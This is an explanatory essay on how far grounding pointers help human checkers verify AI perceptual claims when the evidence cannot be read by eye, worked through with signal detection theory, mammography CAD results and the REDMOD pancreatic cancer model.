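# Limits of grounding when the checker cannot interpret the cited evidence

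## Pointers, checkers and claims beyond the checker's sight

Many AI models take in photographs, medical scans, sound recordings or satellite data and produce statements about them: this lung contains a tumour, a ship lies at this spot, a blackbird sings in this recording. Each of these is a perceptual claim, meaning a statement about what an input shows. Models get such claims wrong often enough that developers train many of them to attach a pointer, an output that gives the place where the evidence for a claim lies. A pointer can be a bounding box (a rectangle drawn on the image), an outline, a crop, a map coordinate or a timestamp. The practice of attaching one to every perceptual claim goes by the name of grounding. (The word has other uses. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, for one, applies it to checking a statement against a written report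 and a reference text.)

Pointers exist largely so that someone can check claims. The checker is the person or program that looks at the cited region (the part of the input that the pointer picks out) and accepts or rejects the claim. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) proposed boxes for machine-written X-ray reports partly to support verification. Checking this way assumes that the checker can interpret the region. That assumption fails for some of the claims where people most want a machine's help, such as claims about cancers that radiologists cannot see.

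### Grounded claims in three kinds of data

MAIRA-2 is a chest X-ray model from Microsoft. Its grounded report is a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation, with zero or more boxes. The model divides the image into a 100 by 100 grid and outputs the top-left and bottom-right corners of each box as grid coordinates. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built from 4,555 chest X-ray studies with boxes drawn by radiologists. A typical claim from it is "Left basal laminar atelectasis", which means a thin band of collapsed tissue at the base of the left lung, and the box goes around that band. A sentence like "No pneumothorax" gets no box because there is nothing to put one around.

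The pointer for a satellite image is usually a place on the map. The United Nations Environment Programme uses a model, MARS-S2L, to look for methane plumes over oil and gas sites. The satellites resolve 20 to 30 metres on the ground, fine enough to tie a plume to a particular facility (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*). The government concerned then receives a report with a picture of the plume, the facility's name and location, and an estimate of how fast the gas is escaping.

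A pointer into a recording is a stretch of time. BirdNET, a program that identifies birds by their calls, saves a clip of each detection and, according to BirdNET's *Segment Review*, puts its start and end times, in seconds, in the file name. General-purpose audio models can also produce timestamps. *TAG-Bench* (2026) tested 21 systems on giving the start and end of every segment that matched a query.

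A pointer is another model output, not a record of what the model looked at, and it can be produced in ways that have little to do with how the model reached its claim. In one step of *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), a language model inserts boxes, taken from a list of anatomical regions, into reasoning that already exists. *Listen First, Then Answer* (Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) found that speech models gave the audio only a small share of their attention even when they answered correctly. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because attention weights are a rough guide to what a model relies on. For satellite images, *Knowing Whether, Not Just Where* (2026) notes that standard training does not by itself ensure that the image supports the location a model gives.

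### Three questions inside one check

Looking at a cited region involves three questions, though it feels like a single act. As soon as the subject gets difficult, answering one no longer answers the others.

The *location question* is whether the region exists and matches the claim's wording. A box for "left basal" should be inside the image, at the bottom of the left lung. Anyone with an anatomical chart can check this much, and so can software. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) describes a model that predicts a box and a real-or-fake label for each finding in a machine-written report. A further step compares the predicted location with the one the report indicates.

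Intersection over union is the usual measure of how closely two boxes match. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. When two radiologists boxed the same finding in PadChest-GR, the median score was only 0.530, so a checker should not treat a slightly misplaced box as a serious error. Larger errors also occur. Jeong and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, to locate spoken sentences in recordings, and only 11% of its time ranges scored 0.7 or better on the same measure. Training on timestamps raised that share to 70%.

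The *content question* is whether the region contains what the claim asserts, such as whether that pale band is collapsed lung or whether that smear is gas. The checker has to recognize these features by eye, and a chart cannot do that for them.

The last question, the *inference question*, is whether the conclusion follows from what the region contains. PadChest-GR leaves out labels such as "pneumonia" because they depend on clinical context. A radiologist can see a whitened patch of lung, but needs facts about the patient that are not in the image to decide that an infection caused it. Diagrams raise a milder form of the same difficulty. *DRAGON* (Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) marks the smallest set of regions that a person needs to verify an answer about a chart, map or circuit. The set often includes the legend and the axes as well as the bar in question. Models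 do poorly at finding the whole set. Even when given the correct answer, Claude Opus 4.6 produced boxes with an overlap score of only 23.8% on one set of scientific diagrams.

A claim can be true even when the box marking its evidence is in the wrong place. Bannur and colleagues scored the truth of each sentence separately from the accuracy of its boxes, taking a radiologist's report as the truth. On PadChest-GR, 56% of MAIRA-2's sentences agreed with that report. Among the agreeing sentences that had boxes, 80% had them in the right place, compared with 69% on a private set of American X-rays. The rest were true but had misplaced boxes, so a careful checker who looked only inside the box might well have rejected them.

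With an ordinary claim, such as "a red car, here" and a box, the checker can answer all three questions at a glance. The box is on the street, it contains a red car, and there is no further conclusion to check. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) measured how long such checks take. Five people judged whether boxes correctly enclosed everyday things such as dogs and birds. They took 1.6 seconds on average, against the 26 to 42 seconds it takes to draw a box by hand. Their error rates were 14.8% for Yes judgements and 8.5% for No, but most errors were about location, on boxes that only roughly covered the object. Similarly, *VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) split captions and image prompts into 8,735 small claims and had people rate each against its picture. The raters chose "cannot judge" for only 2.07% of them.

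### Four ways for a region to be unreadable

Outside everyday pictures the content question can defeat a checker for quite different reasons.

The most common reason a checker cannot interpret the evidence is lack of training. Most people could not recognise a collapsed band of lung even with a box drawn around it, or name a warbler from a three-second clip, but an expert could. *Species detection*, part of the documentation for the wildlife-sound toolkit pamflow, suggests sharing clips with bird experts for confirmation. The remedy is to find the right expert and pay for their time, which can be substantial. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues report that labelling one satellite image for methane by hand often took up to five minutes, perhaps two hundred times as long as checking a box around a dog.

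In the other cases the gap lies between people and machines, and calling in a better-trained person does not close it.

An occult finding is a real condition that leaves a measurable trace in an image but none that trained people can see. Software can add up differences in brightness or texture that are too slight for the eye. The REDMOD study of pancreatic cancer, discussed in a later section, deals with CT scans that radiologists had read as normal. Some developers rule out such claims from the start. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), the model that reads the X-ray may mark a finding as present only if it can name a specific visible sign, and must otherwise mark it absent. This rule favours claims that a radiologist could check by eye, but it also prevents the system from ever reporting an occult finding.

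The signal may also lie outside human vision, as radar and infrared do. Methane leaks are odourless and invisible, as Global Issues' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) notes. Satellite radar produces images at night and through cloud, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Satellite radar and machine learning publicly reveal previously unseen vessel activity*. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* (2024) reports on a study that combined satellite data with AI and found that about 75% of industrial fishing vessels had been missing from public tracking. People look at this kind of data through a rendering, a picture that software makes from the measurements, in which a ship shows up as a bright spot on dark water. A good rendering can make it possible for a person to check a claim. UN analysts work from such renderings, and they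 review every detection the AI flags before a notification goes out, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). However, they are checking the rendering rather than the measurements, so they have to trust the software that made it.

Finally, the evidence may be spread over the whole input. The radiologists who annotated PadChest-GR were told not to draw a box that would cover more than half the image, and 11.7% of the 7,037 abnormal findings have no box, many of them diffuse conditions such as osteopenia (low bone density). A radiologist can still recognise osteopenia by looking at the whole film. But if a model draws on slight regularities across an entire scan that nobody could sum up by eye, a person cannot check the evidence even with the whole scan in view. No crop contains that evidence, and a box around any one part of it would mislead.

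### What an acceptance is worth

The methane detector illustrates how the field measures accuracy. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues tested it at 697 sites that were not in its training data. It flagged 78% of the images that contained a plume, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a test flags, was 0.78. It also flagged 8% of the images without a plume, so its *specificity*, the share of cases without the condition that a test does not flag, was 0.92.

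Dividing 0.78 by 0.08 gives the *likelihood ratio* of a flag, about 9.8: a flag is nearly ten times as probable when there is a plume as when there is none. A ratio of 1 would mean that the flag carried no information. The ratio converts the odds before the test into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 40 images in 1,000 contain a plume, which is close to the share in the full test set. The detector flags 31 of the 40, along with 77 of the 960 empty ones. The odds go from 40:960 to roughly 31:77, and the chance that a flagged image really contains a plume goes from 4% to 29%. That is a large improvement, and most of the flags are still wrong, which is a good reason to have analysts go through them. With a stricter threshold the researchers got a sensitivity of 0.58 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, for a ratio of about 58; of 33 flags, 23 would then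 be right. An older method, which applies a fixed cut-off to a physics-based methane map, caught 79% of plumes but also flagged 69% of empty images. Its ratio is 1.1, so a flag from it tells an analyst next to nothing. (A confidence score beside a pointer is no substitute for this arithmetic. BirdNET cautions that its own scores are not probabilities.)

All these figures depend on a *reference standard*, the procedure whose result counts as the truth. For the 697 sites, that procedure was labelling by experts. If a plume is too faint for the experts to see, they label the image empty, and a detector that correctly finds the plume is scored as raising a false alarm. Under this standard, no system can score better than the people who wrote the labels. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues also used a second standard, from experiments in which researchers released methane at known rates while satellites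 passed overhead, so nobody had to see the gas to know it was there. In this tiny sample, the detector caught every release above 3 tonnes an hour and 5 of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour, with no false alarms on the six images taken when no gas was flowing.

A checker is also a test, so the same arithmetic applies. A checker who accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones gives each acceptance a likelihood ratio of 9. A checker who cannot read the region cannot use its contents to tell true claims from false ones, and so accepts both at the same rate when judging by those contents alone. The ratio is then 1, whether that rate is 90% or 20%. Drawing a tighter box or looking more carefully does not change it.

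Such a checker can still ask the location and inference questions, and will sometimes catch a box on the wrong lung or a diagnosis that goes beyond its evidence. It will miss a false claim if the box is well placed and the conclusion is sensible. A biopsy or a site visit can sometimes settle the matter later, but that takes time and somebody has to arrange it. The problem is to say what remains of the check when the checker cannot answer the content question, and whether anything else can replace looking at the evidence.

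## What a pointer gives the checker: a place to look

To find a small tumour on a chest X-ray, a checker has to look at the right spot and then recognise the tumour. A pointer, such as a box drawn on the image, shows the checker where to look but doesn't help with recognition, because the pixels inside the box stay the same. The pointer's value therefore depends strongly on how well the checker recognises things when looking straight at them.

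### Searching a hundred places, or one

Signal detection theory, which treats perception as a noisy measurement, quantifies this. *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* describes a standard model of yes-or-no search. The observer scores each object in view by how closely it resembles the target, and answers "yes" if the highest score passes a threshold.

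Suppose an X-ray has M places where a tumour could be, and an observer scores each place on what they perceive there. Scores for empty places follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for a place with a tumour have the same spread but a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"). This d′ is the *discriminability*, the distance between true and false cases as the observer perceives them, measured in standard deviations. When d′ = 0, the two curves coincide and the observer cannot tell the cases apart.

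Each additional place gives noise another chance to produce a high score, a point that *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* makes about crowded displays. An observer who has to watch many places therefore needs a stricter threshold to avoid crying wolf. Fix the false alarm rate at 10%, and let Φ(c) be the share of the bell curve below the threshold c. An image with M empty places stays below the threshold with probability Φ(c)^M, so c has to satisfy

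1 − Φ(c)^M = 0.10

With a pointer, the checker has one place to judge, so M = 1, Φ(c) = 0.9, and c = 1.28. With 100 places and no pointer, Φ(c) must be 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.99895, so c is about 3.075.

Now put in a tumour with d′ = 2. With the pointer, the chance that its score passes the threshold is

1 − Φ(1.28 − 2) = 0.76

Without the pointer, the observer misses the tumour only if its own place stays below 3.075 and the 99 empty places do too:

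1 − Φ(3.075 − 2) × 0.99895^99 = 1 − 0.859 × 0.901 = 0.23

Even the 23% overstates how well the observer detects tumours. The tumour's own score passes the threshold in only 14% of images. In the remaining hits, a location with no tumour passed the threshold, so the answer was right by luck.

| d′ at the tumour | Hit rate, 100 places, no pointer | Hit rate with a pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
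| 0.5 | 10% | 22% |
| 1 | 12% | 39% |
| 2 | 23% | 76% |
| 3 | 52% | 96% |

At d′ = 2, the pointer raises the likelihood ratio of a "yes" from 2.3 to 7.6. At d′ = 0, the ratio is 1 with or without the pointer. Searching for a tumour with d′ = 1 is nearly hopeless, but pointing to it is still well worthwhile. The value of a pointer therefore depends heavily on whether the finding is hard to see or impossible to see.

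This calculation assumes that false pointers land on ordinary empty places. If each false pointer instead lands on the empty place that looks most like a tumour to the checker, the checker again needs the strict threshold of 3.075 to keep false alarms at 10%, and accepts only 14% of the correctly placed pointers at d′ = 2. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, and a pointer saves the most work when the machine's mistakes do not resemble the checker's own.

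### Whether people behave like the model

They come close, at least in the laboratory. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, showed four observers 19 patches of visual noise for a quarter of a second. One patch might contain a small striped pattern. When the observers knew which patch to judge, they were right 84.2% of the time, with an average d′ of 2.17. When the pattern could be in any patch, accuracy fell to 69.8% and d′ to 1.22. The researchers then used the first set of scores to calculate how well an ideal searcher with the same eyesight would do, and the observers slightly beat it. The number of places is enough to account for what searching cost them. (Zhang and Geisler also note that going by the highest score is not quite the best rule for a bare yes or no, so an ideal observer would do a little better than the 23% above.)

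Holding false alarms constant is also reasonable. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people's hit rate fell as the search area grew, while their false alarm rate did not measurably change.

A cue helps most with things that are barely visible. Phu, Kalloniatis and Khuu (2016), in *The Effect of Attentional Cueing and Spatial Uncertainty in Visual Field Testing*, told six people where a faint spot of light would appear. For the smallest spots, this improved sensitivity by about 2 decibels, so people could see a spot roughly a third dimmer. The benefit shrank as the researchers named more places where the spot might appear, and it had almost disappeared when they named eight. For the largest spots, the cue made no difference.

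### Which misses a pointer can repair

In the 1970s Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the misses into three classes. About 30% were *search errors*, in which the radiologist's eyes never settled on the nodule. About 25% were *recognition errors*, in which the eyes rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, but for less than 600 milliseconds. About 45% were *decision errors*, in which the eyes stayed longer than that but the radiologist still did not report the nodule. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites similar estimates for mammograms (breast X-rays), with 24% to 36% of missed targets attributed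 to not searching the right area.

In roughly 70% of the misses on flat X-rays, the radiologist was already looking where a pointer would have sent them. Search errors, in which the radiologist doesn't look there, are the kind a pointer can fix directly.

A pointer may also help a little with the other kinds of error. Recognition and decision errors are not sharply separated. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, describe an experiment whose results fitted a continuum better than two separate categories, with evidence building up for as long as the eyes stay on a spot. A box that makes someone look longer might therefore turn some recognition errors into finds. *Errors in visual search* reports that people tend to miss the same low-contrast targets repeatedly, and that drawing attention to these targets reduced the misses somewhat.

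Gaze feedback can sometimes help readers correct even decision errors. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, report that performance improved by 16% when readers got a second look at an X-ray with feedback based on where their own gaze had lingered. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report that other experiments with gaze feedback found little benefit. When feedback helps, the reader had presumably detected something the first time and dismissed it. An occult finding gives the reader nothing to detect, though a long stare at one would still count as a decision error.

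Three-dimensional scans seem to change the share of each type of error. A CT scan is a stack of slices, often hundreds, that the radiologist scrolls through. There is far more to search, but organs don't overlap as they do on a flat X-ray, so a nodule is less ambiguous once found. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, therefore suggests that decision errors may fall as search errors rise. The evidence is thin, and Wu and Wolfe say that nobody has done the right studies. The share of search errors also varies with how people search. Van De Luecht and Reed put search errors in chest CT at 60% for "scanners", who look all over one slice before moving on, and 30% for "drillers", who keep their eyes on one area and scroll quickly through the stack. Williams and Drew note that in virtual fly-throughs of the colon, search errors almost vanished and most misses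 were recognition errors.

One CT study gives enough detail to estimate how much perfect pointers would help. Its radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung tissue in a little over three minutes, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The reader with the lowest recognition rate looked near 100 of the 157 nodules and reported 47 of those. Pointers to the other 57 would add about 27 finds if the reader recognised them at the same rate, bringing the total to 74. The reader with the highest recognition rate reported 103 of the 124 nodules that came into view, and would reach about 130 with pointers to the rest. Both readers would gain about 27 nodules, but the first would report 47% of all the nodules and the second 83%, the same as their recognition rates. Even these totals are probably too high, because nodules that never drew a reader's gaze may well be harder to recognise.

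### Computer marks on missed breast cancers

Since well before the current AI models, radiologists have used pointers in breast screening, in the form of software that marks suspicious sites on a mammogram for a second look. A test of this software in Italy used interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, after readers have judged a mammogram normal.

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, mixed 31 such mammograms with 89 from women who were still free of cancer two years later. On 11 of the 31, reviewers could see a clear abnormality without knowing where the cancer would appear. The other 20 had only minimal signs, which are easier to see in hindsight. Nineteen radiologists read the whole set unaided, then again a week or two later with printouts of the computer's marks.

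The marks raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, and 17 of the 19 radiologists found more cancers. All 19 also recalled more of the healthy women for further tests, and the recall rate among those women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

Discriminability shows whether the radiologists had become better at telling the two groups apart. For a yes-or-no judgement, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The pooled counts give:

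- unaided, 190 of 589 cancer readings and 287 of 1,691 healthy ones: −0.460 − (−0.955) = 0.495
- with marks, 248 of 589 and 405 of 1,691: −0.199 − (−0.708) = 0.509

So d′ barely changed, from about 0.50 to 0.51, but the threshold dropped by a quarter of a standard deviation, which means the radiologists had become more willing to recall patients. A recall was slightly weaker evidence of cancer than before, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 1.9.

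| Cancers | Found unaided | Found with marks | d′ unaided | d′ with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 32.2% | 42.1% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 11 clearly visible | 50.2% | 62.6% | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 20 with minimal signs | 22.3% | 30.7% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

If the marks improved discrimination at all, they did so for the clearly visible cancers, as one would expect if they corrected some search errors. For the cancers with minimal signs, Ciatto and colleagues remark that recalling 20% to 25% of the women at random would have done almost as well.

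The marks were also poor pointers. The software put an average of 2.8 on each case, including at least one on 73 of the 89 healthy cases, and it marked only about half of the cancers. Radiologists who followed the marks had a few suspicious-looking spots to check instead of one big search, and most of those spots were harmless.

The radiologists also seem to have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. For cancers that the software failed to mark, they suspected cancer in 77 of 304 readings without the printouts, but in only 31 of 304 with them. The headline figures omit this loss because Ciatto and colleagues kept every unaided recall and added only new recalls of marked cases. They did so because the software was never meant to be used to dismiss a suspicion. Neither rate could fall under that rule, so 42.1% is the most favourable estimate of the marks' effect.

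The d′ figures are rough. Pooling 19 people with different thresholds tends to understate how well a typical person discriminates, and individual gains in sensitivity ranged from 0 to 29 percentage points. Each pooled d′ has a sampling error of at least 0.06, which could obscure a small real improvement. The marked reading always came second, and radiologists who know they are taking a test may recall patients more freely than they would at work. The figures also describe whole cases, so they don't separate searching from recognising.

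Another study of early software gave more favourable results for the marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that recalls rose by almost a fifth, from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the number of cancers found rose by a similar proportion, 19.5%. In the signal detection model, lowering a threshold always raises false alarms by a larger proportion than hits (41% against 31% in the Italian data), so these marks probably led radiologists to some cancers that they would have recognised but had overlooked. However, the increase amounted to only eight cancers.

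The software has improved a good deal since. Radiologists in one early study rejected 97.4% of its marks, whereas *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* cites work in which newer AI-based software matched or outperformed radiologists. Fewer false marks mean fewer harmless spots to judge, and a reader has more reason to trust each mark. What the reader can see inside the mark stays the same. (Later experiments, covered in another section, test how readers handle boxes from AI systems.)

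Ciatto and colleagues also estimated what the marks would do for a whole screening programme. Theirs missed about 25% of cancers. Of the interval cancers, 11.9% were clearly visible on the earlier mammogram, 26.1% showed minimal signs, and 61.9% were occult, meaning that reviewers could find nothing even in hindsight. (Some of these may have left no trace for a machine to measure either.) With gains of 12.4 and 8.4 percentage points for the two visible groups, the programme's sensitivity would rise by

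25% × (0.119 × 12.4 + 0.261 × 8.4 + 0.619 × 0) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The zero in the last term is an assumption, since the test included no occult cancers. It seems reasonable, because a radiologist who has only the image could probably make nothing of a mark on such a cancer.

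## When the cited region looks normal, or there is no region

Patients sometimes turn out to have pancreatic cancer a year or more after a CT scan that radiologists read as normal. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that looks for the cancer in those scans, REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection MODel), developed at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. REDMOD is right fairly often about something that the person checking it mostly cannot see.

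### The REDMOD study

The researchers gathered scans from 219 patients at several hospitals. Radiologists had found no sign of disease on any of the scans, but every patient was later diagnosed with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer. According to BMJ Group, the study's publisher, 87 patients were scanned 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 76 were scanned 12 to 24 months before, and 56 were scanned earlier still, up to about three years before. The comparison group was 1,243 patients who had not developed the disease up to three years later.

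When a radiologist reads a scan as normal and the patient turns out to have cancer, the radiologist may have overlooked a visible lesion, or the cancer may have been occult. The REDMOD researchers use "occult" for cancers that show no discernible mass even when an expert re-examines the scan, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. AuntMinnie's *More than a third of pancreatic cancers may be missed* reports on two radiologists who reviewed the earlier scans of 46 patients later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The lesion was visible on review in 25.5% of the cases, and pointing to it might have prevented those misses. In 40.4%, the radiologists still found nothing abnormal.

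REDMOD first outlines the pancreas automatically, then applies wavelet filters, which separate the image into layers of coarse and fine detail. It then computes *radiomic features*, numbers that summarise the brightness, shape or texture of a region, such as how often neighbouring points have similar values. The final signature has 40 features, 90% of them from the filtered layers, and a group of classifiers combines them into one risk score.

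Mukherjee and colleagues trained the model on 156 of the pre-diagnosis scans and 813 of the comparison scans, and tested it on the remaining 63 pre-diagnosis and 430 comparison scans. Two radiologists also read scans so that their results could be compared with the model's. The figure for the radiologists' specificity comes from Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*.

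| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancers flagged | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Later cancers flagged more than two years before diagnosis | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| Cancer-free scans left unflagged | 81.1% | 92.2% |

The scans that REDMOD flagged correctly were taken a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancer scan higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.82 (chance is 0.5). With unfiltered features the AUC fell to 0.74, so the filtering contributes a good deal to performance.

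The reference standard was a later diagnosis, so REDMOD could get credit for cancers that no radiologist saw on the scan. This is a great strength of these figures, but they rest on a small number of cancers. The sensitivity figure comes from 63 patients and is compatible with a true value from about 61% to 82%. The groups with the longest lead times were smaller still. Two outside collections, with 539 and 80 patients, gave specificities of 81.3% and 87.5%, but they tested only for false alarms.

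The radiologists' figures also need some care. They flagged far fewer healthy scans than REDMOD did, so part of the gap in sensitivity reflects a stricter threshold. Using the formula for d′ from the previous section:

- REDMOD: 0.61 − (−0.88) = 1.49
- radiologists: −0.28 − (−1.42) = 1.14

The bell-curve model predicts that the radiologists would have caught about 60% of the cancers if they had accepted as many false alarms as REDMOD. That is about four-fifths of REDMOD's 73%, whereas the figures in the table suggest only about half. The gap is wider for scans taken more than two years before diagnosis. On those scans, the radiologists' d′ drops to about 0.7 (if their false alarm rate stays the same), and loosening their threshold would raise their detection rate to only about 42%, compared with REDMOD's 68%. According to Hall (2026), in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*,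 the two radiologists were also fairly junior, with three years of experience after residency.

So these cancers were not completely invisible to the readers, who may have picked up indirect signs. Tovar, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection*, mention a shrunken gland and a widened pancreatic duct as features that go with later cancer. But such signs are unreliable. In an earlier study by the same group, two radiologists reported indirect signs of cancer in 7% and 18% of healthy patients.

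### What the radiologist sees

When REDMOD flags a scan, it doesn't draw a box to show the radiologist why. The developers had no visible lesion to teach the model to mark, so they designed it to assess the whole pancreas, as Hall reports. The closest it comes to marking a region is outlining the pancreas, and it draws the same kind of outline around a healthy one.

The radiologist can answer the location question by confirming that the outline follows the organ. This check matters because a bad outline would spoil the texture measurements. But Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, describes what is inside the outline as a "normal-appearing pancreas" in Mayo Clinic's announcement. To answer the content question, the radiologist would have to judge by eye whether the gland's texture is slightly unusual on 40 measures at once, most of them computed from filtered layers that an ordinary scan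 does not show.

Software could overlay the measurements on the scan as a coloured map. But the radiologist would be looking at the results of REDMOD's calculations, and the map for a false alarm would presumably look as persuasive as the map for a cancer.

A checker who can't read the evidence also can't spot ordinary explanations for a flag. BMJ Group describes the two groups of patients as matched by age, yet gives their average ages as 69 and 64. The pancreas tends to become fattier with age, which changes its texture, so some of the signature could reflect age, though nothing in the study shows that it does. Unless a radiologist can see a tumour, somebody has to rule out this explanation statistically, for instance by comparing flag rates among people of the same age.

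### How checking turns into trust

The checker has two pieces of evidence to add to whatever they knew beforehand: the model's flag, and what they see when they look. The earlier formula for updating odds, known as Bayes' rule, takes one likelihood ratio for each:

odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the look, given the flag

The last term is "given the flag" because it has to compare true and false cases *among the scans that the model flagged*. A checker's agreement is weaker evidence if the same harmless feature tends to fool both the checker and the model. A checker who does well on ordinary scans may do much worse on flagged ones.

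If the checker cannot tell true flags from false ones, the last term is 1, and the odds are the same after the check as they were after the flag. The checker may still sign the report, and other people may take the signature as a second opinion, but the conclusion depends only on the prior odds and the model's reliability.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people with normal-looking scans have a pancreatic cancer that doctors will diagnose within three years, and that REDMOD's test results carry over to this group. REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 people with cancer and 1,871 (18.9%) of the other 9,900, so a flagged person would have a 3.8% chance (73/1,944) of having cancer. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.189 = 3.9, which raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to about 3.9:99.

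The second assumption is a big one, because cancers made up 13% of the test set and GI & Hepatology News quotes Goenka as saying that nobody has yet tested the model at the prevalence it would meet in practice. The chance that a flagged patient has cancer also depends heavily on the prior. It was 36% in the test set, but would be 11% starting from a prior of 3%. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) mentions a potential rise from 3% to between 12% and 15%, which would need a likelihood ratio of 4.4 to 5.7. That is higher than the test set supports, though REDMOD would reach it if its specificity were as good as in the smaller outside collection. Tovar and colleagues calculate that if the general population were screened, even a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right about only 1.4% of the people it flagged.

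A radiologist now looks at a flagged scan from the 1% population. The radiologists in the study missed 61.1% of the cancers and passed 92.2% of the healthy scans, so "I see nothing" has a likelihood ratio for cancer of 0.611/0.922 = 0.66. The table compares them with two hypothetical readers, one who can't tell cancers from healthy scans and one who reports 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy scans.

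| Reader | Chance of cancer after the flag | After "I see nothing" | After "I see something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the cases apart | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Study's radiologists, more than two years before diagnosis | 3.5% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Study's radiologists, all scans | 3.8% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Sees most cancers | 3.8% | 0.4% | 26% |

When a reader who detects most cancers sees nothing, that nearly rules out cancer. The study's radiologists miss most cases, so when they see nothing, it is very little evidence against cancer, and the patient's risk is still two and a half times what it was before the flag.

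The middle rows assume that radiologists are as likely to spot cancer in the people REDMOD misses as in the people it flags, and that their false alarms among healthy people are equally unrelated to REDMOD's. The published figures don't show whether this is true. If we keep the assumption about false alarms but suppose that REDMOD flagged every cancer the radiologists spotted, "I see nothing" would lower the risk to 1.9%. If the two overlapped as little as possible, the risk would be 3.4%, and both figures are far too high to rule out cancer.

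Giving the radiologist a veto would therefore be a mistake. Of the 73 flagged cancers in the example, the radiologist would confirm about 28 and dismiss 45. The remaining flags would be more reliable, since only 146 of the 1,871 false alarms would remain. But the hospital would find only 28 of the 100 cancers, fewer than the 39 that radiologists would find with no model at all. A veto makes sense when the checker can detect the signs better than the model can, but REDMOD is meant for cases where the checker can't.

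The opposite policy, accepting every flag because the model has a good record, relies entirely on that record. The same group's earlier model shows how much a record can change. Tovar and colleagues describe how, in 2022, the researchers compared scans taken before diagnosis from 155 patients with scans from 265 people with a normal pancreas. People outlined each pancreas by hand. The best of four classifiers reached an AUC of 0.98, against 0.66 for the radiologists.

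Under the bell-curve model, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), so an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to a d′ of 2.9, and REDMOD's 0.82 corresponds to 1.3. (That is a little lower than the 1.49 calculated above because an AUC averages over all thresholds.) If both models flag 10% of healthy people, a flag at 1% prevalence means a 9% chance of cancer on the 2022 figures and 5% on the 2026 figures. The likelier causes of the lower AUC are more varied scans, automatic outlines, or an overestimate in the smaller 2022 study. The higher proportion of healthy patients in the newer study would not by itself lower an AUC. A radiologist looking at the flagged scans could not have noticed that the 2022 AUC was too high for the wider range of hospitals.

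In practice, a flag of this kind leads to a different test. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer describes REDMOD as a tool for "risk enrichment", which means selecting people for endoscopic ultrasound, blood tests or MRI. Its output would then be a claim that a few per cent of the people it flags have cancer, which examining one scan could not confirm. Breast and lung screening have agreed steps for resolving borderline findings with further imaging. GI & Hepatology News reports that nobody has defined equivalent steps for a pancreas flagged only by the AI, though the REDMOD group has planned a prospective trial.

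### Looking for a place to point

A signal from the whole gland might still be stronger in one part of it. *Risk prediction of pancreatic cancer using AI analysis of pancreatic subregions* (2022) divided the pancreas into three subregions in each of 108 scans, split equally between healthy people, patients before diagnosis and patients at diagnosis. It then trained a classifier to separate the pre-diagnosis scans from the healthy ones and to identify the subregion likely to develop a tumour. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) mentions that research is under way on whether REDMOD's signal, too, comes from the eventual tumour site.

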